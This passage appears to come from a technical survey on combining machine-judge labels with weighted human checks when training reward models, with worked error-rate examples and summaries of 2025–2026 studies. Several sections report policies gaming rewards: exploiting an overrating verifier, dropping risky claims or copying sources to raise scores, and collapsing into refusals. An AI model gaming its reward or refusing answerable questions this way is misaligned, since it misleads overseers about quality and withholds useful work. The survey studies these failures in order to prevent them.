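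The variance now comes only from the judge's misses, which make up 6% of flagged segments and 1.5% of unflagged ones:

$$\frac{0.1^2\times0.06\times0.94}{450}+\frac{0.9^2\times0.015\times0.985}{50}\approx0.00024.$$

This gives a standard error of about 1.55 points, compared with 1.8 for the weighted human labels alone. The improvement is small because the judge is weak where the weights are large. If it caught 80% of unflagged errors too, the standard error would be 0.8 points. Many false alarms could make the estimate worse. If the judge also rejected 10% of the correct unflagged segments, the standard error would be 4.1 points, and the developer would do better to ignore the judge.

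There is still a 47% chance that the 50 unflagged checks contain none of the judge's misses, in which case the estimate is about 3.45%. The flagged-only design always gives about that figure, with a standard error of about 0.1 points, because it corrects the 60 misses among flagged segments but not the 135 among unflagged ones. The developer would see no sign of the problem in that design's data, since every segment the judge marks as wrong is wrong, and the judge catches four-fifths of the errors that people find.

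The table shows the error rate that a reward model would learn on average from each kind of data. The last column is for a model that can't tell flagged segments from unflagged ones.

| Training data | Flagged | Unflagged | Groups not told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rates | 30% | 2% | 4.8% |
| Machine labels only | 24% | 0.5% | 2.85% |
| 450/50, human labels replace machine labels | 26.7% | 0.5% | 3.1% |
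| 450/50, combined loss | 30% | 2% | 4.8% |
| Flagged-only, combined loss | 30% | 0.5% | 3.45% |

The obvious way to combine human and machine labels is to use the human label wherever a person has checked a segment and the machine label everywhere else. This corrects the machine's errors only in the checked segments. Treating unchecked segments as correct is the same method with a machine judge that labels every segment correct.

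### A loss with no lowest point

The combined loss has a weakness in training that doesn't affect an estimate. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so the terms for a checked segment merge into a single loss with the label

$$\hat y_i+\frac{1}{\pi_i}\,(y_i-\hat y_i).$$

If the judge approves an unflagged segment and the checker marks it wrong, this label is $1-180=-179$. The loss is then about 700 when the model gives the segment a 98% chance of being correct, 0.7 at 50%, and −820 at 1%. The loss keeps falling as the model becomes more certain that the segment is wrong.

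A small model can't exploit this, because lowering its score for one segment lowers the scores of thousands of similar ones that the judge approved. A large network that can memorise the segment could drive the total loss towards minus infinity without learning anything about other unflagged text. The ordinary weighted loss can't fall below zero, so the combined loss is more fragile in this respect. Short training or a penalty on extreme scores would limit the damage.

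### An audit of 35,618 job postings

The example assumes that the judge's mistakes are all misses. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) reports a real case that comes close. A 7-billion-parameter language model labelled LinkedIn job postings as remote or not, and Farahat used the labels to estimate the pay gap between remote jobs and similar on-site jobs. The comparison below uses the employers' own entries as the truth. Pay gaps are on a logarithmic scale, where 0.15 means that remote jobs pay about 16% more.

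| Labels | Postings counted as remote | Estimated pay gap |
|---|---|---|
| Employers' entries | 13.4% | 0.150 |
| Language model | 6.9% | 0.086 |
| Language model, false positives removed | 6.0% | 0.077 |
| Language model, misses removed | 14.3% | 0.153 |
| Same number of misses, chosen at random | 6.9% | 0.128 |

Removing the misses eliminated the bias in the pay gap, whereas removing the false positives did not reduce it. Yet a check of the postings that the model labelled remote would have found few errors, because about 95% of them were remote according to their text. The missed postings, which made up 55% of all remote postings, were scattered through the much larger group that the model labelled as not remote.

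The number of misses accounts for only about a third of the bias. The rest comes from which postings the model missed. It tended to catch short postings that mentioned remote work at the top and to miss long ones that mentioned it once. Long postings were for better-paid jobs. Within groups of similar jobs, the jobs in the missed remote postings paid about 8% more than those in the caught ones.

A larger sample wouldn't have helped. Farahat drew 200 new samples of the same size from the data, and the 95% confidence interval from the uncorrected labels never contained the true gap. In the running example, the judge's 2.85% has no sampling error, because the judge labels every segment.

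Misses don't always cause most of the bias in a regression like this one. Farahat proves that if the mistakes are random and the trait is rare, false positives usually do more harm. With 3% of postings remote and half of those missed, misses would cause half the bias only if they outnumbered false positives by about 33 to 1. That ratio falls to 1.4 to 1 if the missed postings differ from the caught ones by half the pay gap. The bias in an error rate is simpler to calculate, because it is the number of false positives minus the number of misses, divided by the number of segments. In both cases, a developer has to read some of the segments the judge approved to find out which kind of mistake causes more bias.

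Farahat's remedy is an audit that samples both groups of postings and adds the weighted difference between human and machine labels, as the combined loss does. Most of the uncertainty comes from the largest group, where one reading can represent 300 postings. The audit also hides salaries from its readers. When a reader could see the salary, their labels followed pay about three times as steeply, although Farahat calls this difference suggestive, not conclusive. Seeing a segment's risk score or the judge's verdict might sway checkers in a similar way.

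### The correction in preference training

Several groups put this correction into preference training in 2026. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, add it to direct preference optimization (DPO). They compute the DPO loss on $N$ machine-labelled pairs and correct it with $n$ pairs that also have human labels. They prove that the trained policy's shortfall in reward is at most a constant times

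$$\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}}+\sqrt{\nu}\,\|\hat w-w\|,$$

where $v$ measures how flexible the policy is, $\nu$ is the rate at which the judge and people disagree, and $\|\hat w-w\|$ is the error in the estimated weights. The middle term is the same as for $n/\nu$ human labels, so with 10% disagreement each human label does the work of ten in this bound.

Their weights correct for the fact that different language models wrote the pairs, but not for which pairs people checked. In the main experiments, they reversed 40% of the preference labels at random to imitate a poor judge, then restored the true label on a random 20% of pairs. In the last row of the table, a small language model supplied the poor labels and a larger one stood in for people. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs. The figures are win rates against the starting model for sentiment and against reference responses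 elsewhere.

| Task | Mixed labels, uncorrected | Mixed labels, corrected | All labels true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, small model as judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction clearly works better than naive mixing. But Xia and colleagues don't compare it with training on the 20% of true labels alone, so we can't tell from their results how much the machine labels helped.

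*DeDPO* makes that comparison for models that generate images. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, trained two versions of Stable Diffusion on 5,000 pairs of images, of which 1,250 kept their human labels and a vision-language model labelled the rest. PickScore, an automatic score that predicts which images people prefer, gave these results:

| Training labels | SD1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
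| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 machine, uncorrected | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 machine, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

With the correction, a quarter of the human labels did about as well as all of them. The machine labels agreed with people on about 80% of pairs. When the team replaced the judge with CLIP, an older model that agreed with people about half the time, the corrected SD1.5 model scored 21.90. Labels no more accurate than random guesses carry no information about preferences, so the gain over 21.76 must have another cause. It may be chance, or the extra pairs may act as regularisation. With CLIP as the judge, the corrected SDXL model scored 22.57, the same as with human labels alone, as theory would predict.

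Pham and colleagues give every human label the same weight, which is correct if they choose pairs for human labelling uniformly at random. They say they usually do, and that varying the weights between pairs brought little gain. With a weight of 4, each corrected label becomes −3 or 4, so their loss has no minimum either, but they trained for at most 1,000 steps.

### Keeping some of the judge's bias

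Machine labels can't remove all the noise from an unbiased correction, however many there are. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, show this for the gradient, the direction in which each training step moves the parameters. Let $g_h$ and $g_m$ be the gradients from the human and machine labels on the same $n$ checked items, and let $G_m$ be the gradient from machine labels on the unchecked ones. Their method moves the parameters along

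$$g_m+a\,(g_h-g_m)+b\,(G_m-g_m).$$

Setting $a=1$ keeps the gradient unbiased for any $b$. Its variance is then at least $S/n$, where $S$ is the variation in the human-label gradients that the machine-label gradients can't predict. This agrees with Pham and colleagues' results, where the corrected model's score stayed between 21.89 and 21.96 as they kept about 1,200 human-labelled pairs and raised the number of machine-labelled pairs from 3,000 to 98,000.

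A smaller $a$ lets in a share $1-a$ of the judge's bias $B$ and reduces the noise. With unlimited machine labels, the best compromise is

$$a^*=\frac{B^2}{B^2+S/n}.$$

The same trade-off applies to the error rate in the running example, where the judge's bias is 1.95 points and the correction has a standard error of 1.55. The formula gives $a^*=0.61$, so the developer would add only 61% of the correction. The typical error falls from 1.55 to 1.2 points, but the estimate is too low on average, at 4.0%. Under the flagged-only design, the judge's bias would appear to be only 0.6 points, and no choice of $a$ between 0 and 1 would recover the rest.

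Frankel and colleagues adjust $a$ and $b$ during training. To test this on reward models, they shuffled 80,000 preference pairs, kept the human labels on a small random subset, and trained only the final layer of a 3-billion-parameter language model. With human labels on 1% of the pairs and 20% of the other labels reversed at random, their reward model ranked 77% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 70% for an unbiased correction and 64% for human labels alone. The next table shows the accuracy with human labels on 5% of pairs and labels from real judges on the rest. Some of these judges favoured particular styles of response.

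| Judge's agreement with people | Human labels only | Uncorrected mix | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

The judge in the bottom row was a reward model with an untrained final layer, so its labels contain no useful information and the unbiased correction gained nothing from them. ABC-Align still gained five points, so at least part of its advantage comes from something other than the judge's knowledge, perhaps from smaller and steadier updates when human labels are few. ABC-Align also did best in DPO and in reinforcement learning on school mathematics. In DPO with 5% human labels, for example, it ranked 72% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 69% for the unbiased correction and 64% for human labels alone.

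None of these experiments used risk to choose items for human labelling. They support correcting a judge with a random sample of human labels, but they don't test weights that differ by a factor of 81, which the 450/50 design requires.

### Which items people should label

Once a judge has labelled every segment, human checks are most useful where the judge's mistakes are hard to predict. In the running example, the standard error is lowest when about 89 of the 500 human checks go to flagged segments and 411 to unflagged ones, compared with 133 and 367 without the judge. Fewer checks go to flagged segments because the judge's labels already provide much of the information needed about that group. With the best split in each case, adding the judge reduces the standard error from 0.77 to 0.60 points.

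Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, work out such a plan for a budget that covers two kinds of human feedback. Two AI models each propose a label for every item. A person can then supply the true label at a high price or, more cheaply, say which proposal is closer to the truth. For each item, the method sets the probabilities of buying the true label, only the comparison, or nothing, so as to minimise the variance of the final estimate within the expected budget.

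The selection probabilities depend only on the item's recorded features and the two machine labels, so selection is ignorable given that information. Some true labels are always necessary, because even unlimited comparisons would not lead to the right answer on their own. Comparisons are worth buying only if they provide enough information for their price. Dong and colleagues applied the method to a statistical question, how hedging words relate to the politeness of online requests, and did not train a reward model.

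A judge's mistakes can also cancel over the whole output but not among the flagged segments. Suppose a judge overstates the error rate by 4 points for the 2,000 claims with exact figures and understates it by 1 point for the 8,000 plain claims. These mistakes cancel over the whole output, so the judge looks perfectly calibrated. But 80% of the flagged segments contain exact figures, so if the judge is off by the same amounts there, it overstates the error rate among flagged segments by 3 points.

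Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, account for this problem when choosing which pairs of answers the judge labels. Their rule favours pairs whose labels are informative about what people want even after allowing for an unknown bias in the judge. A separate sample supplies trusted human labels. They tested the rule with 17 judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbot answers. Its average policy regret, the loss from acting on an imperfect reward model, was 29.1% lower than that of a matching rule that ignored the judge's bias. They measured regret against a reward model fitted to other human labels. Accuracy in predicting human choices was almost the same for their rule (58.27%), the matching rule (58.21%) and random selection (58.22%).

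### Sending people the likely mislabels

An earlier method, *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), selects pairs for human labelling much as a risk score does, but does not try to make the loss unbiased. GPT-4o first labels every preference pair. The method then trains a reward model on those labels and ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label. People label a batch of pairs from near the bottom of the ranking, where the two disagree. At the very bottom, the method reverses GPT-4o's label without human review.

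The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the machine labels that the previous model agreed with most. The method leaves out many of the uncertain pairs in between. It repeats this cycle several times on a random quarter of the data, then uses the final reward model to label the whole dataset.

On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, accuracy on held-out human preferences rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels alone to 89.6% when people labelled 6% of the full dataset. Those human labels were all in one quarter of the data, so they covered about 24% of the pairs in that quarter. On summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% when people labelled 7% of the full dataset.

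Repetition and filtering were essential. The table compares versions on dialogue over five cycles. The two versions that use human labels use the same number of them.

| Version | Accuracy before the first cycle | After five cycles |
|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 75.0% | 75.7% |
| Human labels, no repetition or filtering | 75.0% | 75.8% |
| Full method | 75.0% | 87.7% |

Choosing the likely mislabels therefore achieved almost nothing by itself. Xu and colleagues also found that, on dialogue, the full method gained 15.9 times as much accuracy per human label as random selection. But the random version didn't filter the machine labels on the other pairs, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of targeting. A version with random selection, repetition and filtering would have been more informative.

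Repeating corrected pairs increases their influence, whereas inverse-probability weights would shrink the influence of pairs that were likely to be selected. RLTHF can still work because it is meant to get as many labels right as possible, not to estimate an average loss. A flexible reward model can learn from an unrepresentative mix of examples if their labels are right and they cover the cases it will score. Without repetition, a corrected pair is outnumbered by similar pairs that GPT-4o mislabelled in the same way. Repeating the correction and dropping the doubtful pairs lets the reward model learn from it, and the improved model then finds other mistakes of the same kind.

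This process depends on the reward model disagreeing with the machine label. If GPT-4o makes the same mistake consistently, the reward model learns the mistake as if it were a human preference. The affected pairs then rank near the top, where people don't check them and training keeps their labels. People do check a few confident pairs before the first cycle, but these make up less than 0.1% of the data and serve only to detect a gross mismatch.

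The held-out accuracy of 89.6% counts confident mistakes, so they can't have affected much more than a tenth of the dialogue pairs. High accuracy is less reassuring when errors are rare. In the running example, a reward model that approved every unflagged segment would be 98% accurate on them but miss all 180 errors. A spot check of 0.1% of the whole output would cover 10 segments. Even if all 10 were unflagged, there would be an 86% chance that they included none of the 135 errors the judge missed in unflagged segments.

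## What the policy learns, and how later rounds of selection respond

Developers use the reward model to train the policy, so errors in the reward model's scores change what the policy writes. The next round of human checks starts from that changed text.

### How errors in the reward reach the policy

Reinforcement learning makes the policy more likely to write whatever scores highly, whether or not anyone has ever checked text of that kind. With the usual KL penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the starting model $\pi_0$, the optimal policy satisfies, for a prompt $s$ and response $a$,

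$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}.$$

If the reward model overrates one response by $\delta$ compared with another, training to this optimum multiplies the odds of the overrated response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.05$, the value Ackermann and colleagues used, an error of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 7, and an error of 0.3 by about 400. An equal error on every response cancels out, so the harm comes from errors that differ between responses. Flagged-only labels don't limit these differences in unflagged text.

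*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how reward errors grow during training. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and an AI model called the verifier decided which criteria an answer met. Three stronger models judged the same answers but had no influence on training. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger models rejected.

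| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria. That figure has a different denominator, but it illustrates why a verifier's accuracy on the old policy's text is a poor guide to its later accuracy. Training favours the answers that the verifier overrates. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its training reward kept rising. The policy trained with the stronger verifier was still improving at the end.

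The errors here came from a weak judge, not from selective labels. But the policy is trained only on the score, so it would likewise exploit any kind of unflagged text that is scored too highly.

### Real improvement in flagged content

If the reward model scores flagged claims accurately, training can make the policy more accurate about them. The closest evidence comes from rewards based on automatic fact-checks of individual claims. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a reward that combined factual precision (the share of claims with supporting evidence) with relevance raised precision by an average of 23.1 points across six benchmarks. Answers also contained 23% more supported claims and won 54.4% of comparisons with the untrained model. When the reward included precision but not relevance, the win rate was 43.5%, apparently because some of the supported facts had little to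 do with the question.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, trained the same 8-billion-parameter model separately with this method and four others, and found much smaller gains. None of the five methods clearly improved on the starting model. The relevance-based method gained 0.017 on one combined score for biographies, and the only other significant gain came from a model that had learned to give one-word answers. But they used only about a tenth of the published amount of training for the relevance-based method and ran each method once, so their results are weak evidence against the gains originally reported.

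Neither study trained policies on human checks or selected claims by risk. Together they suggest that rewards for individual claims can improve accuracy, at least with enough training, but they don't show whether the same happens when only risky claims have labels.

### Avoiding claims that look risky

A policy can also raise its score by making fewer risky claims. When developers multiply segment scores, leaving out a segment always raises the total. In the running example, 2,000 of the 10,000 claims contain exact figures, and 12% of those are wrong. A policy that stopped making these claims would remove 240 errors along with 1,760 correct claims. The error rate of the remaining text would fall from 4.8% to 3%, even though the policy would be no better at getting facts right.

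Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) observed this trade-off in *From Refuse to Richness*. One of their rewards was 1 if an answer contained no unsupported sentence and 0 otherwise. Another weighted that test at 50%, coverage of the points a good answer needs at 40%, and relevance at 10%.

| Model and reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage score | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
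| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Support, coverage and relevance | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, untrained | 20.6% | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| Support only | 51.2% | 0.163 | 8.6 |
| Support, coverage and relevance | 38.2% | 0.461 | 17.8 |

Much of the gain from the support-only reward may come from writing less. Suppose each sentence stayed as reliable as before and sentences failed independently. Cutting Qwen's answers from 16.0 factual sentences to 11.7 would then raise the share of fully supported answers from 21% to 32%, about half of the actual gain. Cutting the DeepSeek model's answers from 19.4 factual sentences to 8.6 would raise its share to 50%, nearly all of the actual gain. The calculation is rough because it treats four different benchmarks as one.

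Rewarding a policy for declining to answer creates a similar incentive. KnowRL, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, gives a reward of 2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. Answering has a higher expected reward than declining only if the policy has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. Their runs collapsed into refusals when they used the learning rate in the released code or skipped an initial stage of supervised training. Another method, FLAME, raised accuracy on attempted questions from 18.1% to 21.5%, but the model attempted fewer questions, and accuracy over all questions hardly changed (3.4% before, 3.2% after).

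*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found that policies can also satisfy a reward for supported claims by copying sentences from their sources. These studies tracked claims, refusals or copying, but none measured whether policies hedged more or made vaguer claims, so the size of that effect is unknown.

### Decline where nobody checks

The closest evidence for an unnoticed decline comes from research on medical advice. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a reward that added up points for meeting individual criteria. Its score on criteria of that kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1. On the same questions, its score on criteria written by physicians and not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

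The first score improved steadily, but two AI judges comparing answers without any criteria preferred the untrained model's in 66% and 94% of cases.

The trained model's answers were four times as long, but length was not the main cause of the decline in the physician score, because cutting answers by 42% left the score unchanged. The researchers attribute the decline to the way the reward added up points. A policy could miss the one decision that mattered, such as telling the user to call an ambulance, and make up the points with easy advice. When they kept the same criteria but gave credit only when every criterion in a group was met, the policy recovered about a third of the loss.

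Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar split even with their stronger verifier. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the untrained one. The trained policy had improved mostly in completeness but declined in factual correctness and relevance.

In both cases, the scored answers got worse in qualities that the reward did not measure. Unflagged segments pose a different problem, because the reward model does score them but has few or no labels from them to learn from. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested this directly by training a policy on checks of flagged segments and comparing the error rate in unflagged segments before and after.

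### A two-thirds improvement that adds errors

To see how much such a decline could matter, suppose that in the running example training cuts the error rate in flagged segments from 30% to 10%, while the rate in unflagged segments rises from 2% to 5%. The risk score still flags 1,000 of 10,000 segments.

| Segments | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flagged | 300 | 100 |
| 9,000 unflagged | 180 | 450 |
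| Total | 480 (4.8%) | 550 (5.5%) |

Checkers under the flagged-only design would find 50 errors in 500 checks instead of 150. They would report a two-thirds improvement, although the system now makes 70 more errors. The total breaks even at an unflagged error rate $u$ where

$$100+9{,}000\,u=480,\qquad u\approx4.2\%.$$

The unflagged group is nine times as large as the flagged group, so a rise of 2.2 points in the unflagged group cancels a fall of 20 points in the flagged group.

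The change results in 200 fewer flagged errors and 270 more unflagged ones, so it still reduces total harm if a flagged error does more than 1.35 times as much harm as an unflagged one. But the developer has to know about the 270 additional errors to make that comparison.

The 450/50 design often wouldn't reveal the added errors in unflagged segments. Its 50 checks of those segments would find 2.5 errors on average after training, up from 1. A developer who investigates whenever the checks find three or more errors would detect the rise 46% of the time and have a false alarm 8% of the time when nothing had changed. To detect the rise 80% of the time by comparing two rounds, with a 5% false alarm rate, the developer would need to check about 460 unflagged segments in each round.

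### Why the weights go out of date

In the 450/50 design, weights of 2.22 and 180 make the 500 labels represent the 10,000 segments the old policy wrote. After training, the same labels and weights still describe the old policy's output, but the developer now needs to know about the new policy's output.

Suppose the new policy writes fewer risky-looking claims, so the score flags only 400 of 10,000 segments. With error rates of 10% in the flagged segments and 5% in the rest, the output contains 40 + 480 = 520 errors, or 5.2%. The old labels and weights give an average estimate of 4.8%. Adjusting the weights to the new group sizes makes the estimate worse, at 3.1%, because the labels still reflect the old error rates of 30% and 2% for the two groups.

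A reward model that reads the text has an advantage here, because whether a claim is true doesn't depend on which policy wrote it. An old label therefore remains valid for the same text, which is why Ackermann and colleagues can reweight old labels towards the current policy. But reweighting can't add information about kinds of text that the old policy rarely wrote. They show that if the reward model is misspecified, the version that best fits the old policy's responses is generally not the best one for the new policy, even with unlimited labels.

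The direct solution is to label the new output. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of this. In each round, they sampled pairs of responses from the current policy for 1,000 instructions, labelled them with a large reward model in place of people, retrained a small reward model and trained the policy again. With a single round, the true reward eventually fell below zero as the policy moved far from its starting point, but after four rounds it stayed positive at the same distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

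Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, though it also gave the reward model more data. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was safer than continuing from the previous round's policy, which often failed to recover after learning to exploit a bad reward.

Wolf and colleagues used a policy with only 410 million parameters and labelled pairs for all the sampled instructions, regardless of risk. Their results support labelling the policy's current output, but they didn't test what happens when an evolving risk score determines what gets labelled.

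### How retraining can lose track of errors

Developers can also use the verdicts to improve the risk score, which creates a loop:

1. The risk score flags segments, and people check some of them.
2. Developers retrain the reward model and the risk score on the verdicts.
3. They train the policy with the new reward model.
4. The policy writes new segments, and the new risk score determines which of them people check.

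This loop corrects overestimates of risk much better than underestimates. If the risk score is too high for some kind of claim, people check those claims and find few errors, and retraining lowers the score. If the score is too low, nobody checks those claims, so retraining has no verdicts that would raise it.

Chance alone can start this process. Suppose 15% of claims about drug doses are wrong, and people check ten dose claims in one round. There is a 20% chance that all ten are correct. If they are, a risk score trained on them might drop below the threshold, and under the flagged-only design people would never check dose claims again. A round with unusually many errors does no lasting damage, because people keep checking dose claims and the estimate recovers.

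The 450/50 design can catch errors that the score misses, which makes it possible to correct the score. If the 9,000 unflagged segments include 450 dose claims, each round checks about 2.5 of them, and the chance of finding at least one error within five rounds is 87%. A single error may not change the score much, though, and retraining can cause its own problems. Lightman and colleagues found that their selection model became unstable when they retrained it repeatedly.

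Valdrighi and colleagues mathematically study *performative prediction*, a loop of this kind in which deploying a model changes the population it makes predictions about. For example, borrowers may improve their finances in response to a lender's credit model. In the reporting workflow, the policy's text changes in response to the reward model.

In their lending example, where everyone would repay, training only on the accepted tenth of applicants pushes the model's single parameter, $\theta$, to its upper limit of 5. Another round doesn't help, because the lender accepts the same people, gets the same labels and arrives at 5 again. This happens from any positive starting value of $\theta$.

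With labels for everyone, retraining would give $\theta=0$ from any starting point. The population in this example doesn't react to the model, so the selective labels alone cause the failure. More labels from accepted applicants wouldn't help, because those applicants fit the extreme model almost perfectly.

### Preparing for the worst case

Valdrighi and colleagues propose to keep the rejected applicants in the training loss and assume the worst about them, within limits. Suppose the lender knows that an applicant's chance of repaying, $\alpha$, lies between $l$ and $u$. Let $\ell_1$ be the model's loss if the applicant would repay, $\ell_0$ the loss if not, and $\Delta=\ell_1-\ell_0$. The expected loss is $\ell_0+\alpha\Delta$, so it can't exceed the larger of $\ell_0+l\Delta$ and $\ell_0+u\Delta$. For rejected applicants, the method uses a smooth upper bound on both:

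$$\bar\ell=\ell_0+\log\big(e^{l\Delta}+e^{u\Delta}\big).$$

Accepted applicants keep their ordinary loss. In the example, even if the lender knows nothing about the rejected applicants, so that $l=0$ and $u=1$, retraining gives $\theta\approx0.1$ instead of 5. The rejected group's predicted chance of repaying is then 47% instead of 0.7%, close to the 50% that full labels would give.

Narrower limits require an assumption about how quickly $\alpha$ can change between similar cases. In the running example, suppose segments with a risk score of 0.7 are wrong 20% of the time, and the error rate changes by at most 0.4 per unit of risk score. Segments with a score of 0.2 could then be wrong anywhere from 0% to 40% of the time. Even a fairly strong assumption can leave wide limits for segments far below the threshold.

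The method also has a guarantee. Suppose that, with all the labels, each round of retraining would leave any two starting models at most $\eta$ times as far apart as before, where $\eta<1$. Let $\kappa$ be the largest possible difference between one update with the worst-case method and one with all the labels. After many rounds, the worst-case method then stays within

$$\frac{\kappa}{1-\eta}$$

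of the model that full labels would lead to.

These assumptions fit language models poorly. The loss must be strongly convex, which rules out ordinary neural networks. The population must also respond gradually to changes in the model, but a round of reinforcement learning can change a policy's writing considerably. The theory also ignores sampling error. With data from accepted applicants alone, the lender can't learn how quickly $\alpha$ changes. Valdrighi and colleagues estimated this rate using a small group of applicants accepted at random. A developer who wanted to use the method for reports would likewise need to check some unflagged segments at random.

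They tested it in a lending simulation with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. It came closest to the model that full labels would produce, and its loss nearly matched that model's. The results depended little on the assumed rate of change. The loss stayed at 0.336 when they misstated that rate by up to 50% in either direction.

Two of the alternatives that Valdrighi and colleagues tried are relevant to human checks. The first, reusing data from earlier rounds, performed almost the same as training on the latest accepted applicants alone. Wolf and colleagues found that pooling rounds helped, but their labels covered all the sampled instructions, whereas labels selected by a threshold leave out much the same cases from one round to the next. The second was a doubly robust estimator, which corrects a model's predictions with weighted labels, much as the combined loss corrects a machine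 judge's. It diverged, and Valdrighi and colleagues suggest this happened because a strict threshold violates the estimator's assumptions.

### Sending new labels to conflicts

Other methods choose new labels by looking for signs that the reward model is wrong, instead of signs that the text is. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, look for conflicts between the reward model and the policy. Their method, SHF-CAS, samples eight responses to each prompt and gives each response the conflict score

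$$\left|\frac{r(s,a)-\mu_r}{\sigma_r}-\frac{\log\pi(a\mid s)-\mu_\pi}{\sigma_\pi}\right|,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the responses to that prompt. The score is high when the reward model rates a response highly but the policy is unlikely to write it, or the reverse. The method selects prompts where the average conflict is above a threshold and the two models also rank the responses differently. New labels for these responses retrain the reward model, which then trains the policy.

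In the safety experiment, the policy had trained on seven categories of harm and the reward model on eight, with one category in common. Larger reward models or GPT-4o supplied the new labels instead of people. The table uses the larger reward models' labels. A higher threshold selects fewer responses, and each random sample is the same size as the conflict sample beside it. Lower safety scores and higher helpfulness scores are better.

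| Conflict threshold | Safety, random | Safety, conflicts | Helpfulness, random | Helpfulness, conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 3.92 | 3.92 | −2.32 | −2.32 |
| Lowest | 2.27 | 1.59 | 0.22 | 2.33 |
| Middle | 2.29 | 1.60 | 0.51 | 2.31 |
| Highest | −0.64 | −2.90 | 1.03 | 3.36 |

In every row, labelling conflicts worked better than labelling the same number of random responses. Liu and colleagues argue that the highest threshold gave the best results because it selects the most important cases. But the random samples also did best at that threshold, even though they were smallest there, so something other than the choice of responses must explain part of the improvement.

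SHF-CAS treats agreement between the two models as fairly safe, which is reasonable if the policy is strong and its mistakes differ from the reward model's. It is less reasonable for unflagged errors, since both models may be confident about the same false claim and so produce no conflict. The reported results can't show how common this is because they are averages over a whole test set. The safety data has labels for 19 categories of harm, so the paper could have reported separate results for categories that received few new labels.

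### Sending new labels to uncertain cases

Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, use the reward model's uncertainty to choose which responses to label while the policy trains. They train three versions of the reward model and save the responses that the policy writes during reinforcement learning. They keep the half on which the three versions disagree most, then the half of those that would most help the policy on a validation set, judging by the gradients. GPT-4 rates the remaining quarter from 1 to 5, and they retrain the reward models on these ratings. GPT-4's ratings matched those of human raters between 84% and 90% of the time, depending on the rating.

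The table compares this with GPT-4 ratings of a random quarter of the responses. A larger reward model scored the final policies.

| Reward model | Helpfulness, random | Helpfulness, selected | Harmlessness, random | Harmlessness, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.88 |

The smaller reward model also ranked pairs of responses for helpfulness more accurately with selected ratings (69.3%) than with random ones (66.4%).

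Three reward models trained on the same flagged-only labels may extrapolate to unflagged text in the same way. They would then all be confident about that text, and the method, which relies on disagreement between the models, would not select it.

Sun and colleagues didn't report results for the responses their method passed over. The closest evidence is from RewardBench, where their reward model beat the alternatives on chat and safety but not on reasoning. They suggest that the selected responses included too few reasoning examples, which fits the concern that a model improves only where it gets new labels. But the training prompts came from a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, so reasoning examples may have been rare even before selection.
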